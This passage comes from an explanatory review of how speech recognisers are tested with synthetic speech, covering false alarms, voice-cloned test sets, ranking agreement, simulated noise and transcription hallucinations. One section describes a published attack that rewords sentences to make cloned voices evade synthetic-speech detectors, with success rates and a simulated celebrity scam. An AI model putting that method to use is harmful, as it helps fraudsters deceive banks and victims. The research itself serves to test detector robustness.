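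Lau and colleagues then listened to a sample of 500 false alarms. Many came from unclear pronunciation. In one clip, the synthesiser didn't pronounce the end of "asked" clearly, and the recogniser wrote "ask". In another, a weak "r" led it to write "offices" instead of "officers". A developer may have less reason to dismiss that error, because many British and Australian speakers don't pronounce the "r" in "officers" either. The study used only one human recording of each sentence, so a correct transcript shows that the recogniser can handle that reader, but other people might still trigger the same mistake.

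All five recognisers are now old. The closest study to a replication on current ones is *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026), which tested Whisper and other recognisers in Turkish. It found false-alarm rates of 23% to 29%, though it counted every error that occurred only on the synthetic version, whether or not another recogniser shared it. False alarms evidently still occur with current recognisers, but individual test tools built for older ones may not work as well. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that SMACK, a tool built for recognisers such as DeepSpeech2, performed poorly on Whisper. The paper's own tool does a form of worst-case testing, adjusting a synthesiser's internal representation of each speech sound to search for natural-sounding clips that change the meaning of the transcript.

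### Predicting false alarms from the text

Checking every failure against a human recording would remove most of the benefit of using synthetic speech. Lau and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict from the text alone whether a sentence would cause false alarms. They tested each sentence with all 20 pairings of a synthesiser and a recogniser, and the network had to identify the sentences that caused more than 10 false alarms.

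Without processing the audio, the network reached a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 96.4% on 6,577 sentences that it had not seen in training. This means that 98.3% of the sentences it flagged had more than 10 false alarms, and that it found 96.4% of all such sentences.

However, they apply to sentences, while a developer has to judge individual failures. A flagged sentence may have 11 false alarms and several genuine failures among its 20 results, so deleting every failure on flagged sentences would also delete genuine ones. A sentence with exactly 10 false alarms counts as safe. The test sentences also came from the same two collections as the training sentences, and their labels came from the same synthesisers and recognisers. Lau and colleagues say the estimator may do less well on other datasets. Someone testing Whisper with a modern synthesiser would need to label new examples first.

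### What 100 failures can tell a developer

If CrossASR reports 100 failures for a developer's recogniser, the listener check suggests that in about 97 of them, a person would understand the clip and agree that the transcript is wrong. The developer will also want to know how many failures would disappear if a person, rather than a speech synthesiser, read the sentences aloud.

Lau and colleagues' figures of 21 to 34% are false alarms as a share of all clips, not of failures. Across all the recognisers and synthesisers, about 25% of clips were false alarms. That would be half of the failures if the recognisers failed on half of the clips, or a third if they failed on three quarters. The share could differ for CrossASR, which discards any clip that every recogniser in its panel gets wrong, whereas Lau and colleagues could count the same clip as a false alarm. They cite developers' expectation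 that a testing tool should produce fewer than 10% false alarms, which makes most sense as a share of the problems that the tool reports. By that standard, synthetic testing does worse than their percentages suggest.

The direct way to find out is to have people read the 100 sentences aloud, ideally several people with different accents. If 60 fail again, the developer has 60 confirmed failures, but not necessarily 60 separate faults, because one badly handled word could cause a dozen of them. *ASDF* (2023) criticises *CrossASR++* for reporting only the number of failures, when developers need more detail to fix anything.

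The 60 failures do not give a failure rate for users either, because CrossASR deliberately picks sentences that are likely to fail. In the 2020 experiment, this selection found between 2.4 and 14.9 times as many failures in five iterations as random selection did, depending on the synthesiser. The test sentences also use the language of the European Parliament, which few people use when talking to a smart speaker.

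Even with a random set of realistic sentences, the count would leave out every case where the synthetic clip passes and a person's voice fails. Imagine that the 100 failures came from 1,000 randomly chosen sentences, with no indeterminable cases:

| Synthetic clip | Correct with a human voice | Wrong with a human voice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (100 sentences) | 40 false alarms | 60 confirmed failures |
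| Correct (900 sentences) | Unknown | Unknown |

If 20 of the 900 passes would fail with a human voice, the recogniser fails on 80 of the 1,000 sentences, or 8%. If 200 would fail, it fails on 260, or 26%. The synthetic test produces the same 100 failures in both cases, so examining them cannot show which rate is correct.

This can happen with real systems. Vosk had a higher word error rate on the human recordings in LibriSpeech than on the output of some synthesisers, and Tuncer and colleagues cite a study in which errors rose almost sixfold from synthetic to real children's speech. To estimate how many failures were missed, the developer has to record people reading some of the sentences that passed. If people read a random 90 of the 900 and 6 fail, the best estimate is 60 missed failures, but the sample is so small that the true number could easily be from about 25 to 125.

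### Rewording synthetic speech to fool a detector

The false-alarm objection carries less weight when the system under test is supposed to receive synthetic speech. Synthetic speech detectors, also known as anti-spoofing systems, classify clips as human or machine-generated, for example to catch a fraudster using a cloned voice. If a detector classifies a synthetic clip as human, that is a real failure, because the detector is meant to catch such clips.

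Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, tested whether an attacker could fool these detectors by changing only the words. Their program removes each word from a sentence in turn, synthesises the result and records how the detector's score changes. It then tries replacements for the words, starting with the most influential. It keeps the replacement that gets the highest detector score for human speech, provided that the new word is the same part of speech and the sentence's meaning, measured automatically, stays close to the original. The synthesiser and the voice stay the same throughout.

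In a small pilot, replacing one random word with a synonym fooled a detector called AASIST-2 in up to 5.7% of cases. In one sentence, changing "successful actor" to "good actor" raised the estimated probability that the speaker was human from 3.6% to 80.5%.

The full search was far more effective, but its success varied greatly with the voice, so a single success rate for each detector would hide large differences. The attack success rate is the share of clips that the detector caught before rewording and missed afterwards. For AASIST-2, it was 82% with a clone of Taylor Swift's voice and 20% with a clone of Oprah Winfrey's. Another detector, RawNet-2, missed 76% of the reworded clips with one American female voice and none with an American male voice from the same synthesiser.

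The researchers also tested two commercial detectors, using 100 sentences for each synthesiser. One detected 95% of the clips from OpenAI's synthesiser before rewording and 32% afterwards. (The abstract describes a fall from 100% to 32%, which doesn't match the results table.) The other still detected 96% after rewording, but it also labelled about 72% of human recordings in a separate dataset as synthetic. Its high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that it can distinguish synthetic speech from human speech, and it would be of little use to a bank with human customers.

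It is unclear why the wording matters. Nguyen and colleagues point out that in a dataset used to train most open-source detectors, the synthetic clips have more complex sentences than the human ones, so the detectors may have learned to associate complexity with synthetic speech. If so, rewordings that made a sentence more complex should have been less likely to pass as human, but they found that these were more likely to pass.

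The attack's odd wording might still make a victim suspicious. In a simulated version of a scam that used Brad Pitt's identity, the program changed "I'm in the hospital" to "I'm in the convalescent", and "I need your help immediately" to "I need your help succinctly". The commercial detector's estimated probability that the speaker was human rose from 0.2% to 62.4% for the hospital passage, which also contained several other replacements. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people would notice the changes.

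The attacker also needs to query the detector at least once for every word in the sentence and again for every replacement, and must see its score each time. To show that an attacker might need less access, the researchers trained a separate model to predict which clips would pass, and it reached an F1 score of 76.5%. But some of that model's inputs come from inside the detector, so someone who can only place a phone call couldn't use it as it stands.

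## Paired comparisons of synthetic and human recordings

To find out how well a synthetic test set can replace a recorded one, researchers run the same sentences through the same recognisers twice, once spoken by people and once by a synthesiser. Without this pairing, the effect of different wording can be mistaken for the effect of different voices. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports word error rates of 19.8% and 22.2% on two collections of real children's speech, and 7.7% and 8.2% on their synthetic counterparts. The synthetic clips weren't sentence-by-sentence copies of the recordings, so easier wording could explain part of that gap. When the wording is the same, a difference in error rates can still come from the voice, the room, the microphone or the way each person read the sentence.

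The false-alarm study by Lau and colleagues and the SLURP check on back transcription both compared synthetic recordings with paired human ones. *Synthetic Twins*, the Turkish study by Tuncer and colleagues, did this too, and also changed the synthetic speech one property at a time to find out which differences from the human recordings matter.

### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose three recognisers get 10%, 20% and 30% of words wrong on human recordings, and 5%, 10% and 15% on synthetic copies. The synthetic test ranks them correctly but halves every error rate, so a developer who knew this could double the results to recover the correct rates. However, the recognisers could make their errors on entirely different sentences in the synthetic copies than in the human recordings, which would mislead anyone who used the test to find faults.

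Tuncer and colleagues therefore measure four kinds of agreement separately. They set the pass marks before computing any results.

| Kind of agreement | What a tester wants to know | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Which recogniser is better? | Kendall's τ between the two orderings | At least 0.80, with at least 90% of clearly different pairs in the same order |
| Absolute error | How many words does this recogniser get wrong? | Synthetic minus real word error rate | Within 2 percentage points for at least 80% of recognisers |
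| Sentence difficulty | Which sentences cause errors? | Spearman correlation of the error rates per sentence, and the false-alarm rate | Correlation of at least 0.60, false alarms at most 20% |
| Calibration | Can a correction recover the real error rate? | Average error of the corrected rate | At most 3 percentage points |

Kendall's τ compares every possible pair of recognisers:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

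Six recognisers form 15 pairs, so one swap lowers τ from 1 to 13/15, or 0.87. The Spearman correlation also uses ranks, but it ranks sentences from easiest to hardest. It is 1 if the order is the same in both versions and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For calibration, the researchers leave out one recogniser, fit a straight line that predicts the others' real error rates from their synthetic ones, and check how well the line predicts the omitted recogniser's real rate.

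### What a synthetic test set is worth

The study also expresses the error of a synthetic test set as a number of real recordings, which it calls the set's worth. Let W be a recogniser's word error rate on all the real recordings, Ŵ(n) its rate on n of them drawn at random, and W(S) its rate on the synthetic set S. The worth is the n for which

E|Ŵ(n) − W| = |W(S) − W|,

where E is the average over random draws, and the researchers average over the recognisers as well. If a synthetic set misses the true rate by 6 points, and nine random recordings would also miss it by 6 points on average, the set is worth nine recordings. It could contain 500 clips or 50,000. More clips reduce the random error in the synthetic result, but they don't remove the difference between synthetic and human speech.

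The random error of a sample shrinks roughly with the square root of its size. Halving the gap between synthetic and human results therefore makes a synthetic set equivalent to about four times as many human recordings as before, and a small change in the gap can change that number a lot.

The same group had already compared nine Turkish synthesisers in *Reading accuracy of Turkish TTS engines* (2026). According to Tuncer and colleagues' summary, the synthetic sets preserved the ranking of the recognisers, but none was more informative than 31 real recordings. A test with 31 recordings can distinguish a good recogniser from a terrible one but is far too small to support an error rate quoted to one decimal place.

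### From a stock voice to a twin

*Synthetic Twins* starts with 743 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection in which volunteers read sentences aloud on their own devices. The researchers wanted to clone each speaker from a different recording by the same person, but their version of the collection doesn't identify speakers. So they used a speaker-recognition model to search 9,650 recordings for the closest voice to each one, and kept the 507 recordings that had a close enough match and a usable pitch measurement. The gender labels agreed in all 265 matches where both recordings had one.

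The synthesiser XTTS-v2 then produced copies of the 507 sentences that were meant to get closer to the originals at each step:

1. A stock voice built into the synthesiser reads the sentence.
2. The stock voice closest in pitch to the real speaker reads it.
3. A clone of the speaker, made from the matched recording, reads it.
4. The clone's audio also gets the recording channel of the original: its balance of frequencies, background noise, loudness and MP3 compression.
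5. The clone reads the sentence again at the original speaking rate, with the channel applied.

Two further versions help separate the causes. One applies the channel to the stock voice without cloning. The other clones the speaker from the same recording it is meant to copy, which should be close to the best cloning can do.

Six recognisers transcribed all the recordings: three sizes of Whisper, MMS, Qwen3-ASR, and a version of XLS-R given extra training on Common Voice. The gaps below are the word error rate on synthetic speech minus the rate on real speech, in percentage points, so a negative gap means the synthetic speech was easier to transcribe.

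| XTTS-v2 version | Sentence agreement (95% interval) | Average gap | Average size of gap | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock voice | 0.38 (0.30 to 0.46) | −5.7 | 5.8 | 9 |
| Matched pitch | 0.38 (0.30 to 0.46) | −7.9 | 7.9 | 5 |
| Stock voice with channel | 0.35 (0.26 to 0.44) | −1.8 | 1.9 | 45 |
| Clone | 0.44 (0.35 to 0.52) | +0.5 | 3.6 | 32 |
| Clone with channel | 0.44 (0.35 to 0.52) | +5.2 | 5.2 | 19 |
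| Clone with channel and rate | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.49) | +13.5 | 13.5 | 3 |
| Clone from the same recording | 0.51 (0.43 to 0.58) | +0.5 | 3.5 | 32 |
| The same real recordings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 251 |

Not every step brought the results closer to those for human speech. Matching the pitch made the voice even easier to recognise. Adding the channel to the stock voice removed most of the gap and raised its worth from 9 to 45, but sentence agreement stayed about the same. Background noise and compression evidently made the recognisers fail about as often as on the real recordings, but not on the same sentences.

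Recognisers' scores on cloned and real speech differed by 3.6 points on average, ignoring the sign. The signed average was only 0.5 points because some recognisers did better on the clones and others did worse, so the differences partly cancelled out. Adding the channel to the clone made the match worse, because a clone already picks up some of the sound of its source recording. Matching the speaking rate made it worse still. The researchers suggest that the synthesiser's speed control may be to blame, but they didn't check whether people could understand the sped-up and slowed-down clips.

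Even the 507 real recordings are only as informative as 251 randomly drawn ones. The researchers chose them for having a matching voice, so their error rate differs slightly from that of all 743. The 95% interval for the 251 figure is 66 to 446, so the equivalent number for any of these sets is known only roughly.

### Three synthesisers compared

Tuncer and colleagues repeated the main steps with two more synthesisers, Chatterbox and VoxCPM2, and then ran the copies through 19 recognisers as a check.

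| Version | Sentence agreement, 6 recognisers | Sentence agreement, 19 recognisers | Worth, 6 recognisers | Worth, 19 recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS-v2, stock voice | 0.38 | 0.40 | 9 | 10 |
| XTTS-v2, clone | 0.44 | 0.48 | 32 | 60 |
| XTTS-v2, clone with channel | 0.44 | 0.47 | 19 | 22 |
| Chatterbox, stock voice | 0.41 | 0.47 | 56 | 66 |
| Chatterbox, clone | 0.55 | 0.62 | 21 | 23 |
| Chatterbox, clone with channel | 0.50 | 0.58 | 122 | 70 |
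| VoxCPM2, stock voice | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2 | 2 |
| VoxCPM2, clone | 0.62 | 0.65 | 3 | 4 |
| VoxCPM2, clone with channel | 0.57 | 0.61 | 7 | 8 |
| The same real recordings | 1 | 1 | 251 | 309 |

Cloning the speakers' voices raised sentence agreement for every synthesiser. With six recognisers, the gain was clear for Chatterbox and VoxCPM2 but could have been due to chance for XTTS-v2, whose clones resembled the speakers least. The closer a synthesiser's clones were to the real speakers, the better they reproduced which sentences were hard.

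The Chatterbox clone with the channel added has the highest worth, 122 recordings (95% interval 49 to 239). The paper compares this with the stock voice's 9 and describes a gain of up to fourteen times, but the 9 is for XTTS-v2. Chatterbox's own stock voice was worth 56. With 19 recognisers, cloning the speaker and adding the channel raised Chatterbox's worth only from 66 to 70. A developer who had started with XTTS-v2 could have got most of the improvement by switching synthesiser. The 122 is also the highest estimate among 15 synthetic versions, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

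VoxCPM2 shows most clearly why one score isn't enough. Its clones agreed best with the human recordings on which sentences were hard, with a Spearman correlation of 0.62, but the recognisers' error rate was 10.2 percentage points lower on the clones than on the real recordings. The clones were therefore worth only 3 recordings, meaning that three random recordings would typically come about as close to the true rate. The correlation misses this gap because it depends only on the order of the sentences. If three sentences have error rates of 10%, 20% and 40% with a human voice and 5%, 10% and 20% with a clone, the correlation is 1, even though the clone halves the average error rate.

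A tester wouldn't necessarily notice the problem by listening to the clips. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026), a separate comparison using automatic quality measures, found that VoxCPM2 did best on several of them for naturalness and resemblance to the speaker. Most customers want clear, natural speech from a synthesiser, but a test set also needs speech with mumbled endings and recordings made on cheap microphones.

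VoxCPM2's clones might still be useful for finding difficult sentences, or for estimating error rates after calibration. If the gap were nearly the same for every recogniser, a developer could measure it on a few and correct the error rates of the rest. The paper's tables don't include calibration results for the twins, so it's unclear how well this would work.

Synthetic speech can also move closer to the right average error rate while matching individual failures less well. The researchers added standard background noise or room echo to speech from another synthesiser, Piper, which was 8.6 points too easy. Its worth rose from 4 to between 31 and 39, but its sentence agreement fell from 0.48 to about 0.40. Adding noise until enough words are wrong can correct an average error rate that is too low, so a high worth is weak evidence that the individual failures are real. Sentence agreement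 and false alarms are better guides for a developer who plans to fix those failures. The XTTS-v2 copies exceeded the 20% limit on false alarms at every step.

### A second collection, and the limits of cloning

The researchers weren't certain that the matched Common Voice recordings came from the same people, so they repeated the Chatterbox steps on 507 recordings from VoxForge, where volunteers read about ten sentences per session and recordings can be matched to a speaker by session. Sentence agreement rose from 0.31 with the stock voice to 0.50 with the clone. Among the 192 recordings they had picked at random, it rose similarly, from 0.34 to 0.51.

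The stock voice was worth 8 recordings (3 to 18), the clone 52 (30 to 76), and the clone with the channel 54 (26 to 95). The same real recordings were worth 156. The stock voice's interval doesn't overlap with either clone's, so this is stronger evidence for cloning than the Common Voice result.

Chatterbox's stock voice was worth 56 on Common Voice but only 8 on VoxForge. A synthesiser's worth therefore depends partly on the human speech that the tester wants to predict, so a developer can't take a figure from a paper and apply it to a call centre.

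Adding the channel usually narrowed the gap between synthetic and real speech when the synthetic speech was easier, but widened it when the synthetic speech was already harder, as with Chatterbox's stock voice on VoxForge. Tuncer and colleagues advise developers to clone the speakers in a small sample of real recordings, then use the worth measured on that sample to choose a synthesiser and decide whether to add the channel.

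Measuring worth requires real recordings, and the researchers say that studies like theirs need several hundred sentences to give clear results. Someone with that many suitable recordings already has a better test set than the best twin. The method would be useful if a much smaller sample were enough, or if the choice made on one set of sentences also held for new ones, such as thousands of drug names that nobody has recorded. The researchers leave the minimum sample size to future work.

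Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the synthesiser's inconsistency. The researchers made a second set of clones from the same recordings, changing only the random seed, and the two sets had a sentence agreement of 0.69. Clones are unlikely to match people much better than the two sets match each other, so 0.69 is a rough upper limit. The agreement of 0.51 to 0.55 between people and their clones is 74% to 80% of that limit.

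Six recognisers also give a noisy measure of how hard a sentence is. Comparing one half of the panel with the other gave a reliability of 0.78 for the real speech and 0.83 for the clones from the same recordings. The usual correction for this noise divides the observed correlation, 0.51, by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities, √(0.78 × 0.83). This raises the correlation to about 0.63, which still leaves a substantial difference.

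The researchers found no simple cause for the difference in error rate between a person's recording of a sentence and the clone's. The size of the difference was unrelated to how fast the person spoke, how noisy the recording was, how much of it was silence, or how closely the clone resembled the speaker. It was slightly larger for longer sentences. Volunteers clearly misread the written sentence in only 5 of the 507 recordings. The remaining gap probably comes from many small details of how a particular person said a particular sentence, such as a hesitation or an odd emphasis, which a clone made from another recording wouldn't reproduce.

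### Rankings outside Turkish

Ranking recognisers is the easiest task for a synthetic test set. In the Turkish results on Common Voice, every Chatterbox version put the six recognisers in the right order, but they ranged from the smallest Whisper model to one of the largest, and even a poor test can tell those apart. A panel of 19 recognisers is harder to rank because many of its 171 pairs are close. On that panel, VoxCPM2's stock voice had a τ of 0.78, which means that about 19 pairs were in the wrong order. The Chatterbox clone had a τ of 0.95, or about 4 wrong pairs.

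Costa-jussà, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *2M-BELEBELE*, a test of how well models understand spoken passages in 74 languages. To find out whether synthetic speech could have replaced their human readers, they had the MMS synthesiser read the sentences from FLEURS, a collection of human recordings in many languages, and ran both versions through three recognisers: Whisper, SeamlessM4T and MMS's own. The recognisers' ranking differed between human and synthetic speech in 10 of the 22 languages, including French and Spanish, which have plenty of training data.

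In Spanish, Whisper had the lowest word error rate on human speech, at 3.4%, followed by SeamlessM4T at 6.3%. On synthetic speech, Whisper's rate was 10.0% and SeamlessM4T's was 9.1%. A developer who tested only on synthetic speech would have chosen SeamlessM4T, which made nearly twice as many errors as Whisper on human speech.

Each of the 10 changes was a swap between two recognisers adjacent in the ranking, although the Swahili swap was really a tie. In four of the swaps, the recognisers were less than one point apart on human speech, so chance could have decided their order, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. But SeamlessM4T gained from nine of the 10 swaps, and random swaps would seldom favour one system so consistently. MMS's recogniser gained only once, so sharing a developer with the synthesiser gave it no obvious advantage.

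The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Across the 22 languages, the order changed in 10 of 66 pairs of models, or 15%, compared with about 11% for VoxCPM2's stock voice in Turkish. Costa-jussà and colleagues treat any change in the ranking as evidence that synthetic data is unreliable for comparing models, while Tuncer and colleagues set a pass mark that allows some swaps. Neither study supports using a stock voice to choose between two recognisers with similar scores.

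Turkish was one of the 12 languages in *2M-BELEBELE* for which synthetic speech didn't change the order of the systems, so a study confined to Turkish could have missed the problem. But even in Turkish, synthetic speech widened the gap between SeamlessM4T and MMS from 0.6 points on human speech (18.6% and 19.2%) to 7.3 points (23.0% and 30.3%).

The direction of the gap also varied. In 59 of the 66 comparisons in *2M-BELEBELE*, the recogniser made more errors on the synthetic voice, whereas the synthetic children's voices and all the VoxCPM2 versions were easier to recognise than the human recordings. Developers therefore have no standard correction they could apply without some human recordings.

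Training a recogniser on synthetic speech can make a synthetic test's ranking even less reliable. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* compares a recogniser before and after training on clones of children's voices from one collection. On the other collection, its word error rate fell from 7.7% to 5.7% on synthetic speech but rose from 19.8% to 26.5% on real children's speech, probably because the recogniser had adapted to the sound of the clones.

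All the evidence that cloning makes a test set more useful comes from one research group, which used recordings of volunteers reading Turkish sentences aloud. Such recordings contain fewer hesitations and corrections than ordinary speech. Cloning would probably improve sentence agreement in other languages too, since it did so with three synthesisers and in two collections, but the figures of 52 or 122 recordings shouldn't be expected to carry over.

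### Clones of benchmark speakers

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the effect of cloning, although its purpose was to test whether recognisers get good scores on public benchmarks by learning the benchmarks' quirks. One of these benchmarks, VoxPopuli, consists of speeches in the European Parliament, and its official transcripts contain many errors. For example, they tend to leave out the opening "thank you" in "Thank you, Mr President". A recogniser therefore scores higher if it leaves out the same words than if it writes down what the speaker said.

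The researchers identified 1,113 probable errors in the official transcripts by looking for places where four recognisers all disagreed with the transcript in the same way. They then counted how often each of 11 recognisers reproduced these errors. The six that scored best on the benchmark reproduced between 18% and 30% of them, and the other five reproduced less than 10%.

To find out what triggered this behaviour, they had a synthesiser read the same sentences in several voices. The recognisers behaved much as they did on the real recordings when the voices were cloned from benchmark speakers, but many of them transcribed the words actually spoken when the voice was generic. Cohere-Transcribe reproduced 30% of the errors on the real recordings, but only about 2% when generic voices read a screened subset of the corrected sentences.

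A related test silenced a spoken number in the recording and measured how much the surrounding sound helped the recogniser guess it. For Cohere-Transcribe, the real recording made the correct number about 4.6 times as probable per character as silence did. The factor was 3.5 with a clone of a benchmark speaker, 2.5 with a clone of someone from a newer parliamentary recording, and 1.7 with a generic voice (all converted from the published logarithms). Whisper showed no such decline, and the generic voice helped it most, so poor synthesis is unlikely to explain Cohere-Transcribe's decline.

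As in *Synthetic Twins*, cloned voices came closer than stock voices to reproducing a recogniser's behaviour on real recordings. But these clones imitated other speakers from the benchmark, not the person who gave the speech, so a clone can reproduce the behaviour without matching the original speaker. The measure also captures only part of sentence difficulty, because the researchers kept a synthetic clip only if at least one of the 11 recognisers transcribed it perfectly. This removed 7% to 16% of the clips, probably including many of the hardest.

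The study by Lebryk and colleagues also complicates the goal of matching real recordings. If a recogniser has learned the quirks of a benchmark, its score there is inflated, and a clone that reproduces the score will reproduce the inflation. A generic voice would agree less well with the benchmark but might better show how the recogniser handles a new customer's voice. *Synthetic Twins* used public collections as its standard of real speech, and one recogniser in its panel had trained on Common Voice. The clone's advantage also appeared on VoxForge, a separate collection, so familiarity with Common Voice can't fully explain it. A developer who wants to predict errors for customers should still compare the synthetic set with new recordings of those customers, which no recogniser could have seen in training.

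## Human recordings with simulated noise, rooms and telephone lines

Even the best voice clones reproduced only part of what makes a person's speech hard to recognise. A tester can avoid this problem by using human recordings and simulating only the conditions, such as an echoing room or a bad telephone line. These changes to the sound don't alter the correct transcript, so one recording can serve for dozens of tests. The results can still mislead if the simulated conditions differ from real ones, or if the people in the recordings speak more carefully than users do.

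### Building the distortions

The simplest distortion is added noise. Its strength is usually given as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power).

At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels they are equal.

To add echo, a tester needs the room's impulse response, which is what a microphone would pick up if someone made a single, very short click where the speaker stands. The click arrives directly, then again and again, more faintly, after bouncing off the walls and furniture. Digital sound is a long series of numbers, and each one acts like a small click. A program therefore replaces each number with a scaled copy of the impulse response and adds up the overlapping copies, an operation called convolution:

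y(t) = Σ h(τ) s(t − τ) + n(t).

Here s is the clean speech, h the impulse response, n the noise and y the finished test clip. The tester can measure h in a real room or calculate it from a model of one.

Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, use five distortions in WildASR, their benchmark for speech recognisers.

| Condition | What the program does | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Simulates rooms in which sound takes longer to die away | 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds to fall by 60 decibels |
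| Distance | Keeps the room the same and moves the speaker away from the microphone | 4, 8 or 16 metres |
| Telephone line | Reduces the sound to 8,000 samples a second and compresses it | GSM (older mobile phones) or G.711 (landlines and internet calls) |
| Clipping | Cuts off the peaks of the sound wave, as an overloaded microphone does | Top 40% of amplitude values flattened |
| Noise gaps | Inserts steady noise between stretches of speech | 3 or 5 gaps of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds |

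### Adjusting scores for difficulty

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) is a larger collection of 114 test conditions. It distorts clean recordings of English audiobooks and talks and Spanish audiobooks, with most distortions applied at four strengths. The background noise comes from real recordings, while some impulse responses are measured and others simulated. The benchmark also includes unaltered recordings of meetings and dinner parties, and some synthetic speech.

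In a plain average, the harshest conditions would dominate. Shah and colleagues therefore divide each increase in errors by an estimate of how badly the distortion damages the sound:

adjusted score ∝ (WER on distorted speech − WER on clean speech) / difficulty.

The difficulty is the average output of two programs, DNSMOS and PESQ, that predict how listeners would rate the sound quality. A slight treble boost has a difficulty of 11.6 and the strongest hiss 100.9, so the same increase in errors counts almost nine times as much with the treble boost. This makes sense, because it is more surprising when a recogniser fails on a barely altered clip than when it fails on one where the noise is as loud as the voice.

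But sound quality isn't the same as intelligibility. On the benchmark's scale, synthetic speech has a difficulty of 15.7 according to DNSMOS and 83.4 according to PESQ. PESQ compares a clip with the original recording, so a change of voice raises the difficulty even if every word is clear. Averaging the two gives 49.6, far from either estimate.

The adjusted scores aren't error rates either. With accented Spanish, the error rate of the recogniser Canary-1b rose by about 205 percentage points, which became an adjusted score of 700. That category alone raised its Spanish average to 120, compared with 12 for a large version of Whisper, although Canary-1b was fairly robust in the other Spanish categories. In English, Whisper came first and Canary-1b fifth, even though Canary-1b led a public leaderboard at the time.

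### Real and synthetic children

WildASR uses only human recordings, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Tay and colleagues tested seven recognisers on them, including Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe and audio language models instructed to transcribe, such as Gemini 3 Pro.

To show why they avoided synthetic speech, the researchers had a synthesiser read the transcripts of their English recordings of children. Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real recordings. The synthetic clips imitated broad features such as pitch but lacked the children's hesitations and unsteady articulation.

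The paper gives synthetic results only for Whisper, but Whisper's result on real children wasn't unusual. The other six recognisers had error rates between 18.2% and 29.4%. The real recordings may have been made with worse microphones or more background noise, so the voices might not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer who relied on the synthetic speech would have missed most of the errors, whatever their cause.

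The models' high error rates would be less worrying if people couldn't understand the recordings either. Independent annotators listened to WildASR samples in random order and had an average error rate of 4.7%. The paper doesn't say how many samples they heard, or how many were of children or had added distortion. This result suggests that much of the benchmark is intelligible, but it can't be used as the human error rate for any particular condition.

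### The same noise in reading and conversation

WildASR applies its five distortions to recordings of people reading sentences aloud, from the FLEURS collection, and of spontaneous conversation, from MagicData. The effect of the noise gaps depended heavily on the type of recording. The table gives average error rates across the seven recognisers. The English figures are word error rates, and the others are character error rates, which use the same formula with characters instead of words.

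| Language | Reading, original | Reading, with gaps | Conversation, original | Conversation, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1% | 6.7% | 19.9% | 87.6% |
| Chinese | 7.8% | 13.2% | 14.6% | 24.9% |
| Japanese | 5.1% | 10.0% | 19.7% | 138.7% |
| Korean | 5.9% | 12.8% | 19.5% | 140.5% |

The gaps add an average of only 1.2 seconds of noise per clip. They raise errors by less than three percentage points on English sentences read aloud, but by almost 68 points on conversational recordings. A developer who tested only the read sentences might reasonably decide to work on something else. A test that uses human recordings can therefore still be unrealistic, because people read aloud differently from how they talk.

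Tay and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variability of conversation. Clip length may also matter, because some conversational clips contain only a couple of words, such as "ah yeah", and a single invented sentence then adds many errors relative to the number of words spoken.

The 87.6% is not an estimate of how often callers would have trouble, because the inserted noise is artificial and steady and starts abruptly. A pause in a real call usually has much the same background as the speech around it. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026), a study of training recognisers to cope with noise, found that random hiss was a poor substitute for recorded environmental noise.

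An average can also hide a large difference between recognisers. On English reading, G.711 telephone compression raised the average error rate from 4.1% to 10.4%, mostly because Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 48.3%. None of the others exceeded 6.6%, and without Qwen2-Audio the average rose only from 3.8% to about 4.2%. The paper breaks down results by distortion and recogniser only for read speech, so it's unclear how evenly the failures on English conversation were spread across recognisers. They weren't confined to one weak system, though, since Gemini 3 Pro's error rate averaged 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps across the four languages.

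The error rates of audio language models can also vary with the wording of the typed instruction to transcribe. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with ten wordings. The standard deviation of its error rate across them was 46.1 percentage points on Chinese children's speech, but at most 0.6 on the English recordings of children, older adults and people with various accents. Two testers who worded the instruction differently could therefore reach very different conclusions about the model from the same Chinese recordings.

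### Invented words and rates above 100%

An error rate above 100% means that the recogniser added words, since mishearing or omitting every word would give only 100%. For the Korean conversations with noise gaps, the average of 140.5% implies at least 40 added characters per 100 in the correct transcript.

Researchers call fluent text with no basis in the recording a hallucination. In one WildASR clip, the speaker said only "so Putin took the". The recogniser transcribed those four words correctly, then added another 16 about Putin's opinion of the West, for a word error rate of 16/4, or 400%. Other recognisers turned a distorted "ah yeah" into "I'm with breast", and "who identified" into "I don't know if I can." For a clip of someone saying "Yeah", one output an apology for being unable to listen to audio files.

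Such errors are especially risky for a voice agent that acts on the transcript. The invented words often form a plausible sentence, so a component that receives only the text has little basis for rejecting it. Tay and colleagues mention a case in which "no I can" became "no I can't".

They also report a hallucination error rate, meant to capture changes in meaning that word and character counts miss. On very short Japanese clips, Whisper Large V3 had a character error rate of 154.1% but a hallucination error rate of only 9.4%, probably because a few very long invented passages caused most of its character errors. Nova 2 had the opposite pattern on speech that mixed Chinese and English, with a word-and-character error rate of 33.7% and a hallucination error rate of 68.4%.

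### Simulated rooms and real rooms

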